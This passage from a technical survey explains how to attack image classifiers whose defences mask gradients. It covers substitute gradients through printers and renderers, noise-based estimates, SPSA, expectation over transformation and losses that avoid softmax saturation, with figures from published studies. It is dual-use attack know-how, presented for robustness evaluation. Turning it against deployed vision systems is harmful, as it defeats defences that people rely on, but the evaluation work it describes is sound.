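The forward pass can include physical steps. Xu and colleagues printed images on an office laser printer, photographed the paper with a handheld phone and fed the cropped photographs to ResNet-50. Nobody has an exact formula for the printer and camera together, or for its derivative. So at each PGD step, the team printed the current image, photographed it, computed the gradient at the photograph and applied that gradient to the digital image.

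They used six ImageNet photographs, of which the classifier got five right when printed without an attack. PGD took 12 steps of one grey level. The table shows how many of the six printed images the classifier still got right:

| ε, grey levels | Ordinary PGD, then printed | PGD through the printer and camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD fooled the classifier on all six images before printing, but printing undid some of the attacks. The attacks optimised through the printer were weaker in digital form, where the classifier got three to five of the images right. Six images and one printer are too few to estimate a success rate, but the consistent improvement at three limits suggests that the identity gave a useful direction.

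Xu and colleagues argue that PGD needs only the sign of the estimated gradient, and that this sign is always right because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. But a printer and camera also blur neighbouring pixels together, so the identity approximation can give the wrong sign, as it can with an averaging filter. Xu and colleagues also mention that imperfect cropping shifts pixels and breaks the assumption.

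A step that moves pixels further needs a different substitute. In a second experiment, they attached adversarial patches to objects in a driving simulator, whose 3D renderer isn't differentiable. A patch pixel can end up almost anywhere in the camera image, so they used a separate, differentiable renderer for the backward pass. Changing the patch by at most 8 grey levels reduced an object detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22%.

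### When the substitute weakens the attack

The identity function is a poor substitute for a step that moves or mixes pixels, and a trained substitute can be even worse. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies a random series of transformations such as crops, blurs and JPEG compression. BaRT's designers had evaluated it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

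Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and attacked it on 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with ε = 16 grey levels and 40 steps. "Mixed" means the exact gradient where one exists and the trained network elsewhere:

| Transformations in the defence | No attack | Trained networks | Identity | Exact | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | – | 25.2% |
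| Only differentiable ones | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% | – |

In the second row, every transformation had a working derivative, and replacing these derivatives with those of the trained networks made the defence look more than twice as robust. One reason is that the networks were designed so that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, but cropping and enlarging a picture 224 pixels wide can move content much further. The networks had also trained on unmodified images, whereas in the attack they received images that earlier transformations had changed. And when several transformations are applied in a row, their derivatives are multiplied together, so one bad derivative can ruin the whole product.

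Räber and colleagues had more success with a trained substitute. They used a U-Net, a larger network that combines fine detail with information from across the picture, and trained it to imitate an image compressor. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4 grey levels with ten PGD steps. The last three compressors are neural networks, and for JPEG the "own gradient" comes from Shin and Song's simulation:

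| Compressor | No attack | Own gradient | Identity | Trained U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior's own gradient is useless for the attack. When Räber and colleagues replaced it with random numbers, the attack did equally badly, even with 400 steps. Using either differentiable substitute instead breaks the defence. HiFiC and CRDR are different because they fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, that the compression removed. The attack works with their own gradients and is much weaker with either substitute.

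An evaluator who tried only the identity would have measured CRDR's robust accuracy as 56.4%. Even the 35.9% is too high, since the compressor's own gradient lowered accuracy to 19.2% with 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images. The best gradient can also change with the perturbation limit. At ε = 16 grey levels, the U-Net's gradient sometimes did better than CRDR's own.

It therefore makes sense to start with the exact gradient wherever one exists and replace only the steps that block it. If the attack still fails, the evaluator can also try the identity function and a trained substitute, and count an image as robust only if it withstands every version of the attack.

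## Using noise to obtain a gradient

Adding random noise is another way to get a slope from a flat step. If a pixel's value lies just below a rounding boundary, noise pushes it over in some draws but not in others, and the share of draws that cross changes smoothly as the value changes. Attackers use noise to imitate rounding, to estimate the slope of a step function and to search over discrete pixel levels. When the defence itself is random, the attacker has to average out its noise.

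### Uniform noise in place of rounding

The simplest method replaces round(x) with x + u while computing the attack. Here x is a pixel value in grey levels and u is a random number spread evenly between −½ and ½. The derivative with respect to x is 1, and the network sees errors of up to half a level, as it would with real rounding. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Recoverable Privacy-Preserving Image Classification through Noise-like Adversarial Examples*, trained an image-encryption network this way so that its output would survive being saved as a PNG file. For x on the 0 to 1 scale, their stand-in is

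clip(255x + u, 0, 255)/255

The clip still blocks some of the gradient. A pure white pixel goes above 255 whenever u is positive, so its derivative is zero in half the draws. *RAND* (2023), a paper on training networks for low-precision hardware, notes that uniform noise models rounding well but not clipping.

There is a proof that links this noise to real rounding. Add u before rounding, and write x = a + r, where a is a whole number and r is a fraction from 0 to 1. The sum x + u rounds up to a + 1 when u is at least ½ − r, which has probability r. Otherwise it rounds to a. The mean is therefore

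(1 − r)·a + r·(a + 1) = a + r = x

A pixel at 120.3 rounds to 120 in 70% of draws and to 121 in the other 30%, so its mean is 120.3. Because the mean equals the unrounded value x, its slope with respect to x is exactly 1, as the straight-through estimator (STE) assumes. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses the same two probabilities to round a network's weights.

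However, the proof is about the average pixel value, while the attacker needs the slope of the average loss. The result extends to that slope if everything after the rounding is linear. Suppose instead that the loss is (v − 120.5)², where v is the value that reaches the network. At x = 120.3, the derivative without rounding is −0.4, and both x + u and the STE give this value on average. But with noisy rounding the network receives either 120 or 121, and the loss is 0.25 for both. The average loss is therefore 0.25 for every x between them, so its true slope is zero.

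*LOTION* (2025) gives the general correction for a quadratic loss. Random rounding with mean x adds ½ tr(HΣ) to the average loss, where H is the Hessian of the loss and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rounding errors. For one pixel with curvature h and levels Δ apart, this term changes the slope by ½hΔ(1 − 2r), where r is now measured as a fraction of the spacing. In the example, h = 2, Δ = 1 and r = 0.3, so the correction is +0.4 and cancels the −0.4. With 8-bit rounding the correction is usually small, because networks are nearly linear over one grey level. For the same curvature, it can be about 36 times as large when a defence rounds to eight levels.

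Gaussian noise can replace the uniform noise u if it has the same standard deviation, which is 0.289 grey levels, or about 0.0011 on the 0 to 1 scale. The rounding error has this standard deviation too. *GDNSQ* (2025) argues that any zero-mean noise with this variance has nearly the same effect on training, and *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks* (2019) found matched Gaussian and uniform noise indistinguishable in networks with two-valued activations. For rounding, though, the match isn't exact. With Gaussian noise of this size, the slope of the average rounded value varies from 0.62 at whole levels to 1.39 halfway between them. The slope is always positive, so it never reverses the direction of a pixel's step.

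Image-compression researchers have used uniform noise in training for years. *On Uniform Scalar Quantization for Learned Image Compression* (2023) identifies the main drawback: the network trains on noisy decimals but later receives rounded values. *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (2020) reduces this mismatch with a smooth rounding curve that steadily approaches true rounding during training. Recent attacks on multimodal language models, such as the one in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, also use noise to prepare for 8-bit storage.

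### The slope of a smoothed step

The second method needs no derivative of the model at all. Let f be any function of a pixel value x, including one with jumps, and let z be a standard Gaussian random number. Averaging f over noise of size σ gives a smooth function:

F(x) = E[f(x + σz)]

To differentiate it, write v = x + σz and turn the average into an integral over v, with φ for the Gaussian density:

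F(x) = ∫ f(v) · φ((v − x)/σ)/σ dv

Now x appears only inside φ, which is smooth, so f never has to be differentiated. Since φ′(s) = −s·φ(s), differentiating φ((v − x)/σ) with respect to x multiplies it by (v − x)/σ², which equals z/σ. This gives

F′(x) = E[f(x + σz) · z]/σ

The formula amounts to adding random noise to the input, running the model, multiplying the output by the noise, and averaging over many draws. If the output tends to be higher when the noise is positive, the slope is positive. For a whole image, z is a list with one random number per colour value, and the same formula gives the full gradient.

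Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, extend the proof to other kinds of noise whose density has no jumps. This excludes uniform noise, whose density jumps at the ends of its interval and is flat inside it, so the formula would return zero for every draw. Averaging a step over uniform noise gives a ramp with sharp corners, where it has no derivative. *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (2025) notes that earlier work had to smooth twice with a uniform distribution to get a derivative everywhere.

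Take a function that is 0 when a pixel is below 127.5 and 1 when it is above, with the pixel at 120. The ordinary derivative is zero. The smoothed slope is φ(7.5/σ)/σ, and the last column shows how many draws it takes to estimate it with a standard error of 10%:

| σ, grey levels | Draws that cross the step | Smoothed slope | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009% | 0.0002 | about 1.1 million |
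| 8 | 17% | 0.032 | about 530 |
| 30 | 40% | 0.013 | about 230 |

With σ = 2, almost no draw reaches the step, so the estimate is nearly always zero. With σ = 30, the estimate needs few samples, but it describes the function averaged over a range far wider than a perturbation limit of 8 grey levels. A large σ therefore causes bias, because the attack follows the slope of this averaged function instead of the original, while a small σ causes variance. For an attack on coarse rounding, a σ close to ε is a sensible starting point, since smaller noise misses steps that the attacker could reach.

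A small σ also causes problems where the function is smooth. If the loss is about 2 and σ is 0.001, each draw contributes about 2,000 times z, even if the true slope is 1. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) notes that the variance of this basic estimate grows without bound as σ approaches zero. The remedy is to subtract f(x) from every output, which removes the large constant but leaves the mean unchanged because z averages to zero. Petersen and colleagues illustrate this with a constant function, for which the plain formula returns random numbers and the corrected one returns exactly zero.

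Another remedy is to use each draw twice, as z and as −z, which gives [f(x + σz) − f(x − σz)] · z/(2σ). The constant cancels here too, but Petersen and colleagues found that such pairs generally did worse than their other methods of reducing variance.

### SPSA and other estimates from outputs

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses these pairs, but every entry of the random pattern v is +1 or −1 instead of a Gaussian number. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack:

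1. Draw n random patterns v.
2. For each, run the model on x + δv and x − δv, and compute [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] · v/2δ.
3. Average the n results and use the average as the gradient.
4. Take a step, project the image back inside the limits and repeat.

SPSA divides by each entry of v, which could make the estimate very large if the entries were Gaussian and some were close to zero. When the entries are +1 or −1, dividing by them gives the same result as multiplying. With only one pixel, the estimate is the central difference, which is also the slope of f averaged over uniform noise between −δ and δ. With many pixels, the changes to the other pixels add noise to each pixel's estimate, and this noise averages out over many choices of v.

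*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that an SPSA estimate takes two model runs regardless of image size, while ordinary finite differences take two runs per colour value. This comparison understates how many runs SPSA needs, because a single estimate is very noisy. If the loss is linear over the step and all 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 image have the same magnitude, averaging estimates from 100 noise patterns, which takes 200 model runs, gives the correct sign for only about 57% of the values. A sign step then changes the loss by about 14% as much as it would with the exact gradient. Under the same assumptions, averaging over 3,072 patterns gives the correct sign for 84% of the values.

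The attack can still work, because many weak steps add up. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA against JPEG compression at quality 75 on ImageNet, with ε = 2 grey levels. Accuracy was 15% on adversarial images made for the unprotected classifier and 0% on those made with SPSA. Against PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8, SPSA reduced accuracy from 75% to about 10%. They still describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than using gradients.

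### Choosing among discrete pixel levels

An attack can change the probability of each level a pixel might take, instead of changing the pixel value directly. He, Wei and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) against a defence that reduces images to a few levels per pixel. The attack gives each pixel one adjustable score per level, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The attack then draws an image from these probabilities, runs the classifier on it and adjusts the scores.

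Drawing a level at random normally blocks the gradient. To avoid this, the Gumbel-Softmax method adds a random number −log(−log U) to each score, where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking the level with the highest total selects each level with exactly its softmax probability. To compute the gradient, the method replaces this pick with a softmax of the totals divided by a temperature.

For a 1-bit pixel, suppose black has a score of 1 and white a score of 0, so black has a 73% chance of being drawn. If the random numbers added to these scores are 0.2 for black and 1.5 for white, the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, and the draw is white. The soft version is 65% white at a temperature of 0.5 and 95% white at 0.1. A low temperature brings the soft version closer to the actual draw but gives almost no gradient when one level's total is much higher than the other's.

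He and colleagues compared this with a simpler attack, which ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, checks after each step whether the rounded image fools the classifier, and restarts from several random points. Both fooled the classifier on every image at the settings below. The numbers are mean L2 distances on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Images and bits per value | Gumbel-Softmax | Simpler attack | Rounding the original, no attack |
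|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 7.48 | 3.86 | 2.56 |
| MNIST, 3 bits | 5.72 | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, 7 bits | 5.63 | 1.33 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 bits | 2.32 | 0.95 | 2.27 |

Gumbel-Softmax always produces an image already on the allowed levels, so its distance can't be smaller than the distance from rounding in the last column. He and colleagues give this as part of the reason for its larger changes. This limit explains the CIFAR-10 result, where the attack added only 0.05 to the distance from rounding. On the 7-bit digits, however, rounding gives a distance of only 0.03 and the attack's was 5.63, so the search itself must have been poor.

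The 100% success rate therefore shows that 1-bit rounding doesn't remove adversarial examples, but the distances are weak evidence of how close the nearest one is. The method also takes more computation as the number of levels grows. A CIFAR-10 picture needs 24,576 scores at 3 bits and 786,432 at 8 bits.

### Averaging over a randomised defence

Some defences change the image or the network at random on every run. The attacker then wants an image that fools the model on average over the random choices t, so the quantity to raise is E[L(f(t(x)))]. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients, which leads to the algorithm for expectation over transformation (EOT):

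1. Draw m random settings from the defence's own distribution.
2. For each setting, run the model on the current image and backpropagate to the original pixels.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Take the usual step and project.
5. Draw new settings and repeat.

Unlike the Gaussian formula, EOT needs a working derivative for each draw. If the defence contains rounding or another flat step, the attack has to use a substitute derivative for that step in each draw. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence that drops random pixels and fills them in with a non-differentiable method. The dropping is differentiable, so the paper suggests approximating only the filling-in, and its attack averages 40 gradients with different pixels dropped.

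In their 2018 survey, Athalye and colleagues used EOT to break two randomised defences. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random and scales up the rest. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step from a single draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step, and also had to repair gradients that exploded because the code divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

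The other defence enlarges a 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and pads it at a random position to 331 × 331, giving 12,528 possible arrangements. Its designers attacked 21 fixed arrangements together, measured 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues didn't need to cover every arrangement in each step because they drew new ones each time. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in ten runs out of ten. The earlier attack was weaker because it could overfit to its 21 fixed arrangements.

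### How many draws to use

The random error in the averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of m, so four times as many draws halve it. Those runs could instead pay for more steps. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated five published attacks with a single draw per step and, for three of them, a smaller step size. Three of the defences were from the 2018 survey:

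| Defence | With averaging: steps × draws, success | One draw: steps, success |
|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 1,000 × 30, 100% | 1,000, 99% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30, 100% | 200, 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10, 100% | 500, 100% |

PGD already averages over the randomness, because each step uses a new draw and the steps add up in the image. Uesato and colleagues used one draw per step against random resizing and reduced accuracy to about 1%. In one of the other two cases, both versions of the attack computed 4,000 gradients, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time with explicit averaging and 96.1% without it. Explicit averaging can therefore help even with the same number of gradients, though not by much for these defences.

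Defences with more randomness need more draws. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 draws to 20 reduced a defence's measured accuracy by about 6 points at ε = 1 grey level and about 19 points at ε = 8. At ε = 8, 6.3 of those points came from going from 10 draws to 20, so 20 were probably still too few. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that five draws worked much better than one for its transfer attack, but ten worked only slightly better than five. An evaluator can check for this by doubling the draws, then separately doubling the steps, until neither lowers robust accuracy.

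### The 2022 study of random transformations

More draws don't help much if the rest of the attack is badly suited to noisy gradients. After showing that trained substitutes had made the BaRT defence look too strong, Sitawarin and colleagues built the best defence of this type that they could. It used 33 kinds of differentiable transformation, with an automated search to set their strengths. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 grey levels and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 16:

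| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT and cross-entropy | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their new attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The new attack made three changes to reduce the noise in the gradient or the effect of that noise. It averaged the logits over the draws before computing the loss, which was the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. In the backward pass, it halved the gradient through each block of layers relative to the connection that skips the block. It also combined several momentum terms that forget old gradients at different speeds. On the ImageNet subset, changing only the momentum reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. Across the losses and backward passes compared, the stronger attacks had less variable gradients.

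AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops at the first wrong answer, which proves success against a fixed model but may be due to chance when the model is randomised. A conventional evaluation would have put this defence's accuracy at 70% or more on the ImageNet subset, well above the 37% of an adversarially trained model without randomness. Under the new attack, its accuracy was far below 70%, though the attack took over a thousand steps to level off.

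An evaluator can also switch the randomness off. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) made fixed versions of several randomised defences and found them about as robust under PGD as the originals. Where that holds, an evaluator can attack the fixed version, which is easier, and get a good estimate of the random version's robustness. Randomness can even help an attacker who can retry, because an image that fools the model in 10% of runs has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

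### Noise or a fixed surrogate

For plain 8-bit rounding, a fixed surrogate is the better first choice, because the STE gives a slope of 1 in one run, while noise gives the same slope only on average, with added variance. Sometimes the average over noise has an exact formula. In *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024) imagine rounding a JPEG coefficient z at random to a multiple kq of the step size q, with probability proportional to exp(−α(z − kq)²). They use the mean of this random result as a smooth rounding function, so training needs no random sampling. With q = 1 and α = 5, the function's slope is 0.13 at multiples of q and 2.5 halfway between them.

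Noise is worth using when nobody knows a good surrogate, for example because the step is a closed program or makes a hard choice that doesn't resemble the identity. It also helps when the loss changes sharply from one level to the next, since a surrogate's slope at one point can then be misleading. In that case, the attack has to pass noisy inputs through the real step and estimate the gradient from the outputs. Adding noise but keeping the STE would still give the wrong slope, as in the example with the squared loss. Against a randomised defence, the attack has to average over the defence's randomness, either within each attack step or across many.

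Whichever method produces the image, the final score must be measured with real rounding and without the noise the attack added. With noise, a pixel at 120.3 rounds to values that average 120.3, but the real model always receives 120. Because real rounding gives only one result, an image that fools the model in 70% of noisy draws may still fail. Noise can also spoil an attack that would have worked with real rounding.

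The final scoring keeps the defence's own randomness on and uses new draws that the attack hasn't used. Scoring can take more runs than the attack needed per step. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that attackers typically average over 10 to 30 draws, but found that its own defence needed about 150 runs per image for a stable result.

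## Gradients that vanish although every step is differentiable

A model's gradient can become unusable without any rounding, compression or randomness. Every operation has a derivative, but the product of the derivatives is too small for the computer to store or points in a useless direction, often because of the loss function. Surrogates and added noise don't address this directly, because every step already has a derivative.

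### How cross-entropy saturates

In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y. Its derivative is pᵢ for the logit of a wrong class i and p_y − 1 for the logit of the correct class. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes

Each term raises one wrong class's logit relative to the correct one, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. With two classes and a gap Δ between the logits, the single weight is 1/(1 + e^Δ), which is close to e^−Δ when the gap is large. Each extra unit of gap then divides the gradient by about 2.7.

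The computer rounds these numbers as well:

| Gap Δ | Exact weight | 32-bit derivative, wrong class | 32-bit derivative, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| 95 | 6 × 10⁻⁴² | 6 × 10⁻⁴² or 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The last column reaches zero early because 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Once the gap passes about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1, so p_y − 1 is 0. The attack still pushes the wrong class's logit up but no longer pushes the correct one down.

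The wrong class's derivative reaches zero only at a larger gap, because floating-point numbers can get much closer to 0 than to 1. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), a paper on sudden loss spikes in training, puts the 32-bit cutoff at a gap of 149 ln 2, or about 103.3. The same formula gives 16.6 for 16-bit numbers and 744 for 64-bit numbers. Some hardware and software settings round the smallest 32-bit values to zero, which lowers the cutoff to about 87.

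*Busting the Paper Ballot* gives an example that falls between these two cutoffs. For one marked bubble on a ballot, a classifier's logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The smaller probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but it was computed as 0, and the gradient was also 0. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and its gradient was not 0.

PGD's sign steps work with tiny gradients and fail only when the gradient is exactly zero. Attacks that use the gradient's size fail even when the gradient is nonzero but tiny, because a step proportional to a gradient of 10⁻²² does not change a pixel value in 32-bit arithmetic.

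The ballot classifiers had no defence, yet one, a ResNet-20, had a zero gradient at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested. It kept 100% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy at ε = 255 grey levels, which lets the attacker replace any image with any other. The same attack reduced accuracy to 0% when it used a loss computed from the logits.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defence that produced very large logits as a side effect of its training. It uses a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T:

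1. Train a network with the softmax at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

In step 3, the second network learns logits roughly T times larger than usual to fit its labels, because the softmax divides them by T. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the large logits. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100. In most cases, the wrong classes' probabilities and the gradient rounded to zero.

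In the defence's original evaluation on MNIST, the attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. The attack uses derivatives to choose a few pixels to change at a time. It was designed to use derivatives of the logits, but this evaluation used derivatives of the softmax probabilities, which saturate.

Switching back to the logits would not have made that attack work. The attack weights all logits equally, so it may reject a useful pixel because that pixel also raises the logit of a class with almost no probability. Larger logits make this problem worse.

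Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which uses a loss on the logits, succeeded every time on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a random target class, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. The CIFAR-10 changes nearly doubled in size but still averaged less than three grey levels per colour value.

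Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also repaired the older L-BFGS attack. It did not repair the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The fast gradient sign method was already weak, reaching a random target class on the undistilled MNIST network only 42% of the time.

### Losses that avoid saturation

The simplest repair is to leave out the softmax and use the margin between logits:

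L = max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} − z_y

The margin, zᵢ − z_y, where i is the wrong class with the highest logit, is negative when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't. Its gradient is ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), which isn't multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the gap between the two logits grows.

This also makes it easier to choose the constant c that balances loss and distance in attacks that seek the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ for a cross-entropy loss at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. With that loss, a constant large enough to start the attack is therefore about half a million times too large near the end, when the attack should be reducing the distance.

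Another repair keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits by a temperature:

L = −log softmax(z/T)_y

∇ₓL = (1/T) · Σ pᵢ(T) · ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

For the ballot mark with a gap of 97.8, dividing the logits by T = 100 reduces the gap to 0.978. The wrong class's probability becomes 0.27, and dividing by T gives a weight of 0.0027, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily store. The predicted class stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order.

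For AutoAttack, Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that needs no choice of temperature. With z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so training a network to have large logits cannot shrink this loss's gradient. With only two classes there is no third logit, so the ballot study used only the numerator, the margin loss.

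Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set the temperature automatically in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. An earlier version of their method divided the logits by the current gap between the top two and treated that gap as a constant in the backward pass. The new version multiplies the result by a factor t, recalculated at every step to maximise the useful part of the gradient. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + e^t), which gives t ≈ 1.28. The earlier version in effect used t = 1, so it is unsurprising that the new one improved on it only slightly.

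Their comparison used 100 PGD steps with each loss. These are some of the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 grey levels, with AutoAttack figures from a public leaderboard:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Most robust model tested | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
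| Max-margin training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Changing the loss removed almost 40 points of the first model's apparent robustness. No choice of loss brought PGD within seven points of AutoAttack on the third model, so something other than saturation was weakening the attack.

Yu and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's weakness to floating-point error. That explanation is plausible for the 40-point drop but less so for drops of about two points. In one of their worked examples, the top two logits are 3.8 and 3.6, a gap at which 32-bit arithmetic is accurate. Rescaling also changes the weights pᵢ, and therefore the direction of the gradient. Repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the effect of this change from that of floating-point error.

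### Networks with binary weights

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found saturation in networks that save memory by restricting every weight to −1 or +1. Some versions also quantise the values passed between layers (activations), but the input image keeps its full precision.

They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 PGD steps at ε = 8 grey levels, first with ordinary cross-entropy and then with rescaled logits:

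| Network | PGD | PGD, best of 20 starts | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary weights | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

The rescaled attack removed nearly all of the robustness that binary weights had seemed to add. PGD with the DLR loss also reduced accuracy to 0% on the ResNet-18 with binary weights, but only to 4.57% on the one whose activations were binary too.

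Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the logits by a constant β, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/β. The gradient is then β · (p(β) − y) · J, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels and y is now a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A large β pushes p(β) − y toward zero when the image is correctly classified, while a very small β makes the whole product tiny.

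One of their two methods sets β to the inverse of J's average singular value, a measure of how strongly the network amplifies small changes. It then caps β to keep the correct class's probability below 1 − ρ. For d classes, with γ for the distance between the largest and smallest logits, the cap is

β < −log[ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))] / γ

With ten classes and ρ = 0.01, this works out to 6.8/γ, so logits spread over a range of 100 need a β below 0.068. The other method tries a range of β values and picks the one that makes the second derivatives of the loss largest.

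Because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, Gupta and Ajanthan reason that rescaling must have turned some zeros into non-zero values. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but β can also weaken the attack. On an adversarially trained network with ordinary weights, they found that a fixed β of 0.1 raised measured accuracy under PGD from 48.73% to 61.27%. Sign steps ignore the gradient's overall size, so β must have changed its direction. A small β gives all the wrong classes similar weights, so the attack pushes the input towards all of them instead of mainly towards the closest.

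An evaluator should therefore choose the temperature separately for each model, or also run the attack with a margin loss. Rescaling also does not help where J is zero.

### Loss terms that cancel

The margin loss can fail too, because changing a pixel may improve one of its two terms while worsening the other. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the leading wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the correct logit at a rate of 3. The margin rises at a rate of 2, so the attack brightens the pixel. If the correct logit soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck while the model is still right. Darkening the pixel might have raised the wrong logit enough to fool the model.

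*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem and proposes an attack called margin decomposition. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack follows only one term of the margin, either raising the leading wrong logit or lowering the correct one, and it switches terms at each restart. The remaining 80 steps continue from there using the full margin.

On six of 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the margin decomposition attack left accuracy more than two points lower than the best existing single attack did. For a model trained with adversarial interpolation, accuracy was 73.05% under PGD, 52.87% under APGD with the DLR loss and 45.07% under margin decomposition.

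Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training method that replaces the label "100% cat" with, for example, "90% cat and a little of everything else". This teaches the network to give all the wrong classes similar logits, which can leave the wrong-class term with a very small gradient. They tested this by training the same network with and without smoothing:

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
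|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 6 to 11 points without making the network harder to fool. Because only the labels changed, this is strong evidence that label smoothing can mask gradients.

Attacking each wrong class in turn, as AutoAttack does, also avoids much of the problem. AutoAttack reduced the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy to 36.46%. An ensemble that included margin decomposition was at most 0.4 points stronger than AutoAttack on any of the models compared, so margin decomposition adds little to a full AutoAttack run. It is more useful to someone relying on a single PGD attack.

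### Masking learned in training

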